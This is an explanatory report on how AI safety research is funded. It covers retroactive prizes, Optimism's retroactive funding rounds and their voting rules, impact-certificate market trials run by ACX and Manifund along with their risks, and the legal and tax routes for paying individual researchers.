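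By late 2015 the organizers had spent only half the money and were attracting few new applicants. They offered the remaining $5,000 in one simpler round that December. Sellers gave a one-sentence description, an optional link and a price, and the buyers could haggle. The organizers dropped the honest auction because it had taken everyone too much time, and they thought its incentives would never be very good once several buyers made offers at different times. They now considered blog posts and other self-contained writing the most promising things to buy. A large research program with many contributors would have been much harder to price.

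### Prizes for corrigibility research

The Corrigibility Research Fund combines retroactive prizes with ordinary grants. Peter McCluskey, a longtime donor to alignment research, gave money to start it, and Lightcone Infrastructure hosts it. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), the fund promised at least $200,000 for the year, split roughly equally between prizes and grants.

Nobody has to apply for a prize, because Harms looks for good work himself and accepts suggestions. The prizes are for research done in 2026, and the same work can win again, possibly in later years. Allowing repeat wins is sensible because a paper's importance may not be clear within a few months. Manifund reports that the fund paid $27,000 in July and $48,000 at the end of September, $75,000 in total, and hopes to award more than $60,000 in December.

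The first round of grants paid more, $132,000, but applicants had asked for about $2.5 million, according to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*. The eight grants ranged from $1,500 for a physician's pilot study to $35,000 for a benchmark that measures whether AI systems are corrigible. Florian Dietz, an independent researcher who Harms says depends on such grants, received $20,000, and Harms hopes a larger funder will give him more.

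Harms wants grants to start projects and prizes to support them once their quality is proven. This only partly solves the rent problem. At our programmer's $5,000 a month, the average grant of $16,500 lasts a little over three months. The programmer still has to find $23,500 for the remaining months before any prize arrives.

Prizes also reach only work the judge notices. Harms was embarrassed to have missed Rubi Hudson's impressive 2025 paper on corrigibility when it came out. He later gave Hudson's new research group a $20,000 grant, but a less established author might have gone unnoticed for longer. An expert judge also has firm opinions about the field. Harms seems aware of this. In a reply to a critic on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, he said he had already set aside some prize money for another critic of corrigibility.

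### A tiny share of the field's money

Individuals can also ask for retroactive funding. Alex Lintz, for example, requested "mostly retroactive funding" on Manifund for earlier work on how to communicate about AI safety, along with support for a career change. Retroactive payment fits this request well because potential donors could look at what he had already done.

The Corrigibility Research Fund's $75,000 is the only sizable total available for retroactive payments in AI safety in 2026. It equals about 0.004% of the $1.85 billion that the field's main funders expect to give that year. If the fund pays another $60,000 in December, the total will be about 0.6% of what the three main small-grant funds expect to give. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because funders do not report retroactive payments separately and an ordinary grant may partly reward past work, but even ten times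 as much would be a tiny part of the field's funding.

One announced prize could change the figures. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered $5 million to $20 million for starting a system in which leading AI companies inspect one another for security risks. The prize has no deadline, and few independent researchers could win it. The fund will also consider grants to help prepare the inspections, so the winners may get some of their money in advance.

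### Optimism's experiment with software

The largest test of retroactive funding took place outside AI safety. Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, relies on free, open-source software. It set aside 859 million of its OP tokens, a fifth of the total supply, to reward people whose work had already helped it or Ethereum. Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* that the first four funding rounds were worth more than $100 million.

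Selected members of the community, called badgeholders, voted on how to divide the tokens. Each had equal voting power, but Optimism kept changing how it combined their votes, which affects how much each project receives. Suppose five voters each divide 100 tokens between a popular app and an obscure software library. An expert gives the library 90, three others give it 10 each, and the last gives it nothing.

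| Voting rule | Used in | Library's share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic: add the square roots of the votes | Round 1 | 31% |
| Mean: add the votes | Round 2 | 24% |
| Median: take the middle vote | Round 3, and with changes in Round 4 | 10% |

Under the median rule, the result would have been the same if the expert had given the library 10. The rule protects the result from one extreme or dishonest vote, but it also meant that the only person who understood the library had no effect on the result. The S-process would have let the expert fund the library.

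Briman and colleagues prove that none of these rules makes honest voting the best strategy in every case. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which the Optimism Foundation partly funded, describes some ways voters could exploit the rules but does not show that any did. Under quadratic voting, for example, a voter who puts 100 tokens on one project adds √100 = 10 to its score. If two such voters with different favorites each split their tokens evenly between the two projects, each project gains √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1, or 41% more.

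Popularity was a more obvious problem. Gitcoin (2024) reports that Round 3 distributed 30 million OP and that its 146 voters had 644 projects to consider. At five minutes per project, reading everything would have taken each voter about 54 hours. Some applicants tailored their profiles to attract votes. A project needed at least 17 votes to receive anything. Open Source Observer found that projects near that threshold campaigned for votes, and concluded that very large rounds turned into popularity contests.

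Voters were better at judging which of two projects was more valuable than at judging by how much. Open Source Observer found that in Round 3 the median project received 45,000 OP and a project in the top tenth received about 100,000, only about twice as much. Such even payments reward risk poorly, because a researcher with a 40% chance of success needs a payment of two and a half times the cost when the project succeeds just to break even on average.

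In round 4, badgeholders voted on measures of usefulness, such as transaction fees, instead of on projects. The round had only a third as much money as before, and the median award fell to 13,000 OP, but the top tenth still received about 117,000. Voters found it easier to vote on measures and generally thought the top projects were rewarded fairly. But the measures did not capture quality and worked badly for some of the newest kinds of software.

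According to Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)*, Round 5 paid 8 million OP to 79 projects. Voters went back to judging projects, but each had only 20 to 30 to review. Experts and non-experts made quite different choices, and about 80% of the voters who answered a survey preferred the experts'. Awards were again very even, which gave large projects a reason to split into several entries. Cervone guessed from memory that a large project might get 3% to 5% of the money as one entry but 5% to 10% as five. His organization, Open Source Observer, which had itself received retroactive funding, observed that visible work such as reports tended to earn more than deeper work with longer-term effects.

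These results support part of Buterin's claim. Experts who know a narrow field can compare finished projects reasonably well, which is an argument for a specialist judge like Harms. But *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* notes that even in retrospect, it was still hard to measure the size of an effect, identify its cause or compare different kinds of project. AI safety research is probably even harder to evaluate, because software leaves usage records, while a theory about future AI systems may have no measurable effect for years.

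Nobody has shown that Optimism's payments led to better software than ordinary grants would have. After two years, Open Source Observer said it did not yet have the data to tell. In 2025 Optimism switched to monthly payments calculated by an algorithm that voters had chosen. It then compared its spending programs by how much money they had attracted to its network. Optimism's *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* called the return on retroactive funding unclear, but added that the program might still have had an impact that a single measure could not capture. Optimism cut the next season's budgets to 5 million OP in total.

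Optimism then paused the program and opened no new rounds. Its *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) puts total commitments at 81.4 million OP, less than a tenth of what it had set aside, and forecasts that no more OP will enter circulation through the program before May 2027. The remaining 777.6 million OP are still reserved for future rewards, but a developer who worked unpaid in 2025 hoping for a 2026 round has no date for the next one.

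The Corrigibility Research Fund does not guarantee that it will continue either. If our programmer thinks there is only an even chance that the prize fund will still be paying in a year, the chance of receiving $100,000 falls from 40% to 20%. The expected payment falls to $20,000, half of what the tool costs to build.

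## Impact certificates and markets for them

Investors usually take over the risk of an unpaid prize by buying impact certificates, which are tradable claims on any retroactive payment a project later receives. If a funder eventually pays for our programmer's tool, the money goes to whoever holds the certificates then. In the Impact Purchase of 2015, philanthropists bought certificates directly from the people who had done the work. In an impact market, investors buy certificates early and, like venture capitalists, hope to sell them at a profit, but the final buyer is a foundation or other philanthropist.

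### From the auction to the final sale

Manifund's *Impact certificates* describes how a sale works on its site. A founder posts a proposal and the minimum funding the project needs to start. Investors bid in an auction, each naming an amount and a valuation for the whole project. The site accepts bids from the highest valuation down until it has sold all the certificates, and every successful bidder buys at the lowest accepted valuation. If the bids don't reach the founder's minimum, nobody pays and the project isn't funded.

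For example, a team that needs $5,000 might get bids of $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000, $3,000 at $8,000, $2,000 at $6,000 and $3,000 at $5,000. The first three bidders together buy the whole project for $6,000, and the fourth gets nothing. Investors can then trade their certificates while the team works. If a foundation later values the result at $18,000, the investor who put in $3,000 receives $9,000 because they own half the certificates. Founders can keep some certificates and sell them at the end.

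Impact certificates appeal to the foundation because it only has to look at projects that worked. Denis Drescher, who helped build an early impact market, argues that a funder who expects one project in ten to succeed would have a tenth as much evaluating to do. Investors would do the rest, and they could come from countries and professions where the funder knows nobody. The funder avoids this work only if enough investors with good judgment are willing to do it.

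### What an investor will pay

An investor should pay no more for all of a project's certificates than the chance of success times the expected payment, less the cost of waiting:

price ≤ *p* × *V* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the payment the investor expects if the project succeeds, *r* is the yearly return the investor wants and *t* is the wait in years.

Suppose our programmer can build a simpler version of the tool for $20,000, and there is a 25% chance that a funder will pay $100,000 for it. The expected payment is $25,000. An investor who wants 10% a year and expects to wait one year will pay up to $25,000 / 1.1, or about $22,700, for all the certificates. The programmer can then raise $20,000 by selling 88% of them, and the other 12% will bring in $12,000 if the funder pays. With a two-year wait the certificates are worth about $20,700, which is barely enough.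 With a three-year wait they are worth about $18,800, and the programmer can't raise the full $20,000.

A 10% return may not be enough for an investor who will lose everything three times out of four. Spreading the money over ten such projects helps, but two have to succeed just to return the original $200,000, and there is a 24% chance that fewer than two will. The investor may also doubt that the funder will still have money in a year or will agree that the tool is useful, and both doubts lower *p*.

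### What the funder should pay

A funder who pays the full value of each success gains nothing from the market, as a critic pointed out in the comments on Manifund's announcement of its 2024 market. Suppose Alice needs $1 for a project that will certainly be worth $10 to the funder. With an ordinary grant, the funder pays $1 and is $9 better off. In a market, an investor pays the $1 and then sells the result to the funder for $10.

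The 2024 market had a pricing rule meant to avoid this. The funder takes the grant it would have made in advance and divides it by the chance of success it would have assumed at the time. In the example from Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, a fund would give $20,000 to a conference that it thinks has a 50% chance of going well, so it pays $40,000 for one that did go well. (The post describes this as multiplying by the probability, but the example divides.)

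On average, the funder then spends the same as it would on grants. Two grants of $20,000 also cost $40,000 and produce one good conference between them. If a good conference is worth $100,000 to the funder, it gains $60,000 either way. Rachel Weinberg of Manifund answered the critic with this argument.

However, the rule doesn't reward investors for waiting. An investor who agrees that the conference has a 50% chance of success expects to get back only the $20,000 invested, a year or more later. Buying makes financial sense only for someone who thinks the funder has underestimated the project. An investor who correctly puts the chance at 70% can expect $28,000. Our programmer's tool would also fall short of its $100,000 target under this rule, since a funder who would have granted $20,000 at a 25% chance pays $80,000 for success. One commenter who had discussed the design with its organizers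 worried less about the funders than about investors taking risks without extra pay.

It is also unclear how the rule should apply to projects the funder would have rejected. In the critic's second example, Bob needs $10 for a project that the funder thinks has a 1% chance of being worth $100. The expected value is only $1, so the funder would have granted nothing, and dividing that by 1% still gives a payment of zero. But the market should reward an investor who foresaw Bob's success. Weinberg thought the funder should pay the full $100, though she left the decision to each funder. The critic replied that investors might expect one method and then be paid under a less generous one.

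This was a practical problem, because the 2024 market consisted of proposals that one of its main buyers had just rejected. Another commenter thought that made full payment acceptable, since the funder had already funded the bargains itself and gave up little by paying full value for a project it had misjudged. A founder could abuse this by submitting a deliberately weak proposal, paying for the work after the rejection and then asking for its full value. Funders could protect themselves only by refusing to buy.

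### The forecasting round of 2023

Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten (ACX), ran the first trial of the whole mechanism in 2023 with the prediction market company Manifold Markets, whose charitable arm became Manifund. The organizers promised at least $20,000 for successful forecasting projects, and investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. About six months later, five judges valued the results, and the organizers offered to buy each project's certificates at the median valuation.

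According to Astral Codex Ten, the medians totaled $21,125, and only one project had made its investors a profit. Alexander and Austin Chen then raised their offers for two projects they particularly liked, which added $10,000 to the total and brought the number of profitable projects to three.

The most profitable project was Max Morawski's course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland, which drew 60 students when he had expected about ten. The judges valued it at $7,500, but Morawski received none of this because he had sold all the certificates to an investor for $300. The founders of the other two profitable projects, a student forecasting tournament and a betting calculator, had kept about a quarter of their certificates and earned $4,300 between them. The investors therefore got back at most $26,800, about a fifth less than they had put in.

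Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, mainly because he and Chen disagreed with what investors had funded. The largest investment, $8,000, went to subsidize real-money prediction markets, and the judges couldn't see what these added to the many that already existed. Nobody invested in the *Base Rate Times*, a website that presents forecasts like a newspaper. Its founder wanted a valuation of $20,000, which was too high for investors, so he built the site with his own money. The judges later valued it at $6,000. An ordinary grant could have covered his costs up to that amount without anyone agreeing on a valuation.

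The judges also disagreed with one another. One judge, Marcus Abramovitch, valued Devansh Mehta's project to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India at $50,000, more than twice what the other judges gave all 18 projects combined. The median valuation was $1,000. Mehta had not finished, so the judges still had to predict whether he would succeed, which retroactive funding was supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander offered Mehta and his main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded. Assuming success would bring the full $10,000, waiting made sense only if they thought the chance of success was above 10%.

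### Manifund's smaller experiments

Manifund was more positive in its review of 2023, giving impact certificates 7 out of 10 and saying they worked as intended but did not yet have a natural use. It gave the forecasting round the same score, though it thought the projects were not quite as good as those from ACX's earlier round of ordinary grants. A 7 seems generous given what happened in the other rounds.

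In an essay contest on AI with $225,000 in prizes from Open Philanthropy, Manifund offered entrants the chance to sell a share of any prize they might win. Only five essays took part, and none won. Manifund rated the attempt 2 out of 10. In a $6,000 essay contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk, no investors were interested.

The Manifold Community Fund, which paid for projects useful to Manifold's users, tested several changes to the design. Judges made offers every month for three months to give founders and investors quicker feedback. Manifund reports that nobody accepted an offer until the last month, because each one covered only the work done so far and everyone expected the finished project to be worth more. Judges grew tired of the work, and the final evaluations came a month late. The fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects, and the best of them had attracted no investment. Manifund concluded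 that a simple prize would have worked as well.

By May 2024 Manifund was less excited about certificates. It had yet to find a case in which they led to better funding decisions.

### The ACX Grants market of 2024

The most ambitious trial followed ACX Grants 2024, in which Alexander funded 34 of 351 proposals. He invited the other applicants to sell certificates on Manifund. Astral Codex Ten says that about 140 were interested and eligible, but only 44 had completed the paperwork when the market opened in March 2024. The number later passed 50.

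Five funders agreed to consider buying certificates about a year later: three from EA Funds (the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Animal Welfare Fund), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Alexander's own next round of grants. Between them they had millions of dollars a year to give away, far more than the $20,000 promised in 2023. But none committed a specific amount, and Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* told them that each could decide how to value the projects. Alexander also said he would buy nothing he valued at less than half its starting price. If investors had bought a project at a valuation of $20,000 and he later thought it was worth $9,000, he would pay them nothing.

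Investors paid about $50,000 for roughly a quarter of the certificates in 12 projects, which had a combined valuation of about $200,000. By comparison, Alexander and his donors had just given $1.35 million in ordinary grants. About a third of the investors' money, $17,000, came from Anton Makiievskyi, who later financed the grantmaking.ai round. When interest proved low, he gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest and one of them another $5,000.

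Few of the projects concerned AI safety. Alexander was reluctant to judge such proposals, so they were more likely than others to end up on the market, but the organizers planned to remove any that could do serious harm. One AI safety project, the first year of AI Safety Tokyo, reached its minimum funding, according to Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*.

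The funders were supposed to make their offers in 2025. That autumn Alexander announced 42 new grants in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), but wrote, "I haven't gotten to the impact certificates yet," and promised an announcement once he had. There seems to be no public record of a payment since then from him or the other four funders, although a small one could easily have gone unannounced. One of the five, the Long-Term Future Fund, has since closed, so the investors have four possible buyers left.

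| Trial | Invested in advance | Retroactive payments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting mini-grants, 2023 | $33,220 | $31,125 | 3 of 18 projects made a profit |
| Open Philanthropy essay contest, 2023 | Not published | None of the prizewinners took part | 5 essays had certificates |
| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | Not published | $16,000 | The best projects had no investors |
| ChinaTalk essay contest, 2023–24 | None reported | $6,000 in prizes offered | Fewer entries than expected |
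| ACX Grants market, 2024 | About $50,000 | No public record | 12 projects reached their minimum |

### Gambles that pay investors and harm everyone else

Drescher and two colleagues had started their own impact market in 2022, with a prize round for posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. The team later worked on an AI safety version, AI Safety Impact Markets, which became GiveWiki in 2023. GiveWiki does not seem to have become an important source of money and is not among the field's main funders in 2026. Manifund said in its review of 2023 that no notable impact market had existed before its own, though it is not a neutral judge of that.

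*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), by Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author who writes as Ofer, raised a serious objection to the 2022 market. A certificate can rise in value if a project does good, but its value can't fall below zero if the project does harm, so investors share in the benefits but not the harm.

Consider a project with equal chances of doing $100,000 worth of good and $300,000 worth of harm. Its expected social value is

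0.5 × $100,000 − 0.5 × $300,000 = −$100,000.

If funders pay the full value of a success and nothing for a failure, its certificates are worth

0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $50,000,

before the cost of waiting. If the project costs $20,000, a profit-seeking investor will gladly pay for it, even knowing that it will probably make the world worse on balance.

In AI safety, such a project might be an experiment that could reveal a dangerous technique, or a publicity campaign that could intensify the race between AI companies. Ordinary grants have a milder form of the problem, since a single optimistic regrantor can fund something that everyone else opposes. But that regrantor must at least believe the project is good, whereas an investor only needs to believe that it might turn out well and that somebody will then pay for it.

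Cotton-Barratt and Ofer also pointed to a conflict of interest. People who set up an impact market could later sell certificates for having done so, but would lose none of their own money if the market did great harm. The two wanted funders to pay for work on impact markets only in advance. Drescher's team had already accepted prize entries about impact markets, but offered to exclude such entries from future rounds.

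### Do the proposed remedies work?

Drescher's main remedy was for funders to pay no more than a project's expected value, based on what people could have foreseen at the start. Our gamble had an expected value of −$100,000, so its certificates would be worthless and nobody would invest.

This works only if funders can disregard a project's outcome when they estimate how risky it was. A funder looking back on a success may put the chance of disaster at 20% instead of 50%. The project then seems to have had an expected value of 0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $300,000 = $20,000, so the funder pays. The same happens with any estimate below 25%.

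One careless buyer is also enough to undo the work of the careful ones. If investors think there is a 50% chance that someone will pay the full $100,000 for a success, the certificates are worth 0.5 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $25,000, which is still more than the project costs.

Taken literally, the limit would also rule out good projects. The programmer's tool had a 25% chance of being worth $100,000, or $25,000 in expectation. If the funder pays at most $25,000 for a success, the certificates are worth only $6,250 in advance and can't raise the $20,000. It would be better for funders to use the early estimate as a simple test, refusing to pay for anything that looked harmful at the start but rewarding other successes in full. Hindsight would still be a problem with this approach, which is close to what Astral Codex Ten asked of its funders in 2024.

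The other main remedy is curation, in which someone decides which projects may enter the market. Drescher's team ran its market on its own server and could delete any certificate or shut the site down. It was also ready to limit resales and cap certificate prices. A price cap is crude, though, because it applies to every project. If no certificate could sell for more than $30,000, the harmful gamble would be worth at most $15,000 and nobody would pay $20,000 for it, but the same cap would also limit the value of the programmer's tool to $7,500.

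Screening projects one by one is more precise and seems the most practical protection for a small market. But somebody has to judge every risky proposal in advance, much as a grantmaker would, and screening offers no protection if another site opens with looser rules.

Commenters suggested making investors pay for harm, for example by putting up collateral that they would lose if judges decided the project had done damage. For our gamble, the collateral would have to exceed $60,000 before a $20,000 investment stopped being profitable. Few people could put up that much, so the requirement might also exclude honest founders with risky but worthwhile projects. Insurance would spread the cost and still deter this gamble, because an insurer would charge at least $150,000 to cover an even chance of $300,000 in damage, and no investor would pay that for certificates worth $50,000. But someone would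 still have to measure the harm, and no insurer could pay for a true catastrophe.

Letting people bet against bad projects would not help. The certificates for our gamble are worth $50,000 to an investor, so anyone who bets on a lower price will lose money on average.

Drescher answered that prize contests have always rewarded lucky gambles and have not regularly caused disasters. Anyone with money can already offer a reward for anything. He also doubted that investors would put much into a project that the major funders had not said they wanted. So far he has been right about investors, who have put very little into certificates of any kind, but this offers little reassurance if the markets grow. The trials provide almost no evidence about the danger itself, because a podcast about forecasting can't do much harm and the organizers of the 2024 market promised to screen out projects that could.

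### Few investors, and no cash to take home

An impact market needs founders, investors and retroactive funders at the same time, and each group has little reason to join before the others. In 2023 investors spent about $45,000 on certificates through Manifund, while Manifund sent out $2 million in grants. Manifund found retroactive funders the hardest to recruit because most donors think about what their money will make possible rather than about rewarding past work.

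There was also little trading once a project had its money. At first, anyone who wanted to sell had to find a buyer willing to pay the asking price. For the Manifold Community Fund, Manifund added an automatic system that would always buy or sell certificates. But people could not use it to bet against a project unless they already owned some of its certificates, and every price ended up too high. Prices were therefore a poor guide to what informed people thought of the projects.

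American securities law made it harder to attract investors. A site that works like a stock market needs approvals that Manifund did not have. In 2023 ACX avoided this requirement by selling only to accredited investors, people the law considers wealthy enough to take such risks. In 2024 anyone could invest, but the proceeds stayed on Manifund as credit that investors could only give to charity. The investment counted as a tax-deductible donation from the start.

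The credit is worth its full dollar value only to someone who already planned to donate the money. An investor who values a dollar of charitable credit at 80 cents would value the programmer's certificates at 0.25 × $100,000 × 0.8 = $20,000. That equals the cost of the project, so the investor would expect no return for waiting a year. Someone who only wants to make money has no reason to buy the certificates.

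Impact markets were supposed to bring in new for-profit investors. With charitable credit, they mostly attract existing donors, who could have given to the programmer directly. Some of Makiievskyi's 24 volunteers strongly disliked being asked to look for profit, and some found the auctions and valuations extremely confusing. Most of those who answered a survey still enjoyed the experience.

### What a year can reveal

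A commenter on *Invest in ACX Grants projects!* asked what the funders of the 2024 market would learn in a year. One applicant wanted money for a postgraduate degree, whose value might become clear in five or ten years. Another wanted to give away books, and the good they did would be hard to judge even after twenty years. The commenter thought investors in such projects were guessing what grantmakers with much the same information would think a year later.

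The organizers replied that a lot can happen in a year. The student might fail to get into any university, or might already have published good research. The person with the books might have handed them all out or disappeared with the money. Investors would also tend to choose projects that had something to show by the deadline.

This is a fair answer for projects whose main risk is that the work never gets done. But the market then pays for finishing, which is only part of what makes research valuable. If a funder thinks a $20,000 research project has an 80% chance of producing the promised paper, the pricing rule gives $25,000 for the paper, whether or not anyone uses it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators do a similar job without certificates when they predict which projects a panel will like a few months later.

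The Maryland course shows how hard it can be for a judge to value even a successful project. In a rough calculation, Alexander assumed that Morawski would teach for three more years, that 5% of his students would become committed to the movement's ideas, and that about half of those would have found the movement without him. If one of the rest pledged a tenth of their income to charity and another took up useful work, the course might be worth $100,000. Alexander distrusted the result, partly because the same reasoning would make teaching look far better than every other kind of project. Most of the judges valued the course at between $5,000 and $10,000.

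Judging projects later would give better information, but investors would have to wait longer to be paid. At a discount rate of 10% a year, an expected payment of $25,000 in ten years is worth only about $9,600 today. An early investor could sell to someone more patient, but the buyer would also want a return for waiting. The delay is a particular problem for theoretical AI safety research, since its value may depend on AI systems that do not exist yet.

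### Ordinary companies instead

In *What happened to impact markets?* (2026), Chen still calls impact markets the best known system for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale. But he admits that small trials were the wrong way to prove it, because the system was too complicated to be worth the trouble with so little money involved. He had offered to lead a session on impact markets at a conference that year, but nobody signed up, even though the conference's speakers included Christiano, Alexander and other supporters of the idea.

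He proposes instead that founders set up ordinary companies. A small funder could buy shares early, and a large funder could later reward good work with a prize or by buying shares at a higher price. Company law already covers ownership, so nobody would have to invent new contracts. Manifund has applied the same idea to its past grants, valuing the research group Timaeus as if it had been a start-up.

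Companies would solve the legal problem but not the others. Shareholders can't lose more than they invest either, so harmful gambles would remain attractive. Large funders would still have to pay for past work. Many of the field's best-known groups are charities, which have no shares to sell, and a programmer with a $20,000 project may not want to run a company. For now, Manifund plans demonstrations with pretend money and published estimates of impact. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of his post, Chen wrote that Manifund's immediate plans were not "full steam ahead on impact markets".

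One commenter on the original post doubted that retroactive payments would change much, because most of the work would have happened anyway and founders could not be sure of getting paid. The commenter also suggested that funders give extra money to grantees who had done well. Chen thought Coefficient Giving was already doing more of this, through very large grants to groups such as Redwood Research. A successful group can then expect more money without selling certificates. Chen would also like the people who funded such groups early to get their money back, which does not happen with ordinary grants.

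## How the money reaches an individual or a new project

After choosing a project, a funder has to get the money there legally. Much of the money in this field belongs to charities or sits in charitable accounts, and a charity may spend only on its charitable purposes. If it grants $50,000 to another charity, the recipient has the same obligation, as well as its own accounts and trustees. If it pays our programmer $50,000, the programmer's legal status doesn't rule out spending it on personal things, so the funder has to be able to show that the money paid for research.

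Making the payments can be just as hard. Manifund quotes Scott Alexander as saying "Sending money is terrible" after he paid out the first ACX Grants in 2021. He left the payments for later rounds to Manifund.

### What the law asks of the funder

The basic US rule comes from an IRS ruling, *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956), which lets charities pay individuals if the payments further the charity's purposes. The charity should record each recipient's name and address, the amount and purpose of the payment, how it selected the recipient, and any relationship between the recipient and the charity's officers, trustees or major donors. Recording these relationships takes some care in AI safety, where so many people know one another.

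A charity that doesn't document its grants can lose its tax exemption. One charity whose records lacked applications, award letters and follow-up reports lost its exemption, though it had also made improper payments to insiders, according to a copy of the IRS's *Determination Letter 202340019* (2023).

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, face stricter rules. Congress introduced these in 1969 because, according to the IRS, many foundations were giving money to individuals without adequate controls. A foundation now owes a tax on any grant to an individual for travel, study or similar purposes unless it meets the conditions in the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*. The foundation must choose recipients objectively from a reasonably broad group, use a procedure that the IRS has approved in advance, and plan to collect reports on the work.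 The people choosing must not be in a position to benefit from their choice.

A foundation can avoid most of this by giving to an organization that picks the individuals itself. The foundation may know who is likely to benefit, but it can't name anyone or have an agreement that lets it influence the selection. Regranting programs and pooled funds are therefore useful to foundations for legal reasons as well as for their judgment. Prizes are also simpler, because the IRS accepts unrestricted foundation grants that mainly recognize past achievement. A foundation that rewards a finished paper seems to have less to supervise than one that pays for a paper in advance.

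British charities are expected to take similar care. *Making grants to charities and other organisations* says a charity's grant can pay for projects, premises or staff, including overseas, but only for work that serves the funding charity's own purposes. The Charity Commission's *Regulator publishes new guidelines on grant making* adds that funders should understand how a recipient operates, check that it is genuine and make sure they can monitor the grant. This guidance is about organizations, but trustees have the same duty to protect the charity's money when they pay an individual. An individual has no published accounts to check, so the funder has to rely more on references, a written agreement and reports.

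Foreign payments add more work because a funder has to check recipients against sanctions lists, find a bank that will make the transfer and collect evidence from another country. One American charity offered photographs and brief statements from relatives instead of spending reports from its foreign grantees. The IRS revoked the charity's tax exemption, partly for this reason (*Determination Letter 1350041*, 2013).

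### Companies and policy work

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh writes that legally complex grants made him limit himself to what the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) could handle. His examples are grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, and to work close to policy or advocacy, even when it was nonpartisan. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants did not cause this problem. The successor fund can still make legally complex grants, and Parikh understands that CEA is working on easier procedures for them.

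When a charity funds a company, the company's owners may profit from charitable money. Investments and loans reduce this problem because the charity can get something back. Jueyan Zhang, for example, invested $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon through Manifund. A charity can also agree to buy a specific piece of work. Manifund gives the example of a $10,000 agreement for three long essays, and a funder could buy the programmer's tool in the same way.

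Lobbying rules complicate funding for policy work. An American charity can't support election candidates and can spend only a limited amount on influencing legislation, while a private foundation generally owes tax on money it spends that way. According to its *FAQs*, Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects, can support nonpartisan policy research, but a paper in favor of a particular AI safety bill counts toward its lobbying limit. Lightcone Commons can send money to individuals, companies and the kinds of nonprofit that can lobby more freely, which makes it useful for work that other funders find hard to support.

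### Four routes

A *direct grant* goes straight to the researcher. A *fiscal sponsor* is a charity that receives the money for a project, which usually becomes a legal part of the charity. The researcher can take a job at a *host organization*, such as a university or research institute, which receives the grant and pays a salary from it. The researcher can also set up a *new charity* to receive the grant.

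| Route | Fee | Delay | Who handles the tax | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grant | Usually none for the recipient; Manifund asks donors for 5% | Days to weeks after approval | The recipient | Mostly the recipient |
| Fiscal sponsor | Usually 5% to 10% | Time to sign an agreement and join the payroll | The sponsor, through payroll | The sponsor |
| Host organization | Negotiated with the host | As long as hiring takes | The host, through payroll | The host |
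| New charity | No percentage, but its own running costs | A few months for a small US charity | The charity, through payroll | The charity |

Many donors need the recipient to have a sponsor. Most donor-advised funds give only to established charities. A donor who wants to support an independent researcher from one of these funds can give through Manifund. Otherwise, the researcher has to find a sponsor.

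Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, charges 5% to 10% of a project's income, depending on the project's size, staff and complexity. It hires the project's leader, handles the accounting and legal compliance, and works with projects in most countries. Under *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, Convergence Analysis charges about 7% of a project's spending but requires the project to spend at least $100,000 a year, so a programmer whose only funding is a $50,000 grant would not qualify.

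The sponsor's legal responsibility also gives it control over a project. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, by an employee of Rethink Priorities, which sells sponsorship services, points out that a lawsuit over one project could hurt every other project under the same sponsor. Sponsors are therefore cautious and may restrict hiring, travel and spending. They may also own the results. Under the *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026) from Superbloom, a sponsor outside AI safety, Superbloom owns a project's intellectual property unless a written agreement provides otherwise. A researcher building software should settle ownership before signing.

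A researcher becomes an employee whether they join a host organization or a fiscal sponsor. But a host usually expects a say in the research, while a sponsor mainly wants the work to be legal and charitable.

Starting a new charity gives the founders the most control and the most paperwork. One commenter on the Rethink Priorities employee's post recommends that American groups expecting $50,000 or less use a short application form, which may take a few months of correspondence with the IRS. One $50,000 grant fits within that limit, but a second grant in the same year would exceed it. Approval can be backdated to the charity's founding if it files within 27 months. In Britain, according to the Charity Commission's *Get funding to start a charity*, most charities with incomes under £5,000 don't have to register, but that is too little to pay a salary.

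### What is left of $50,000

Suppose the programmer gets $50,000 for six months of work in 2026, is single and lives in Texas, which has no state income tax. The budget below uses 2026 federal tax rates. The costs of a desk, computing and health insurance are assumptions, and real prices vary widely.

| | Direct grant | Through a sponsor charging 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Sponsor's fee | $0 | −$5,000 |
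| Desk at $400 a month | −$2,400 | −$2,400 |
| Computing | −$2,600 | −$2,600 |
| Health insurance at $600 a month | −$3,600 | −$3,600 |
| Self-employment or payroll tax | −$6,360 | −$5,170 |
| Federal income tax | −$2,410 | −$1,880 |
| Left to live on | $32,630 | $29,350 |
| Per month | $5,440 | $4,890 |

Self-employment tax pays for the public pension and health programs. After the desk and computing, the programmer has earned $45,000. The tax is 15.3% of 92.35% of that amount:

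0.153 × 0.9235 × $45,000 ≈ $6,360.

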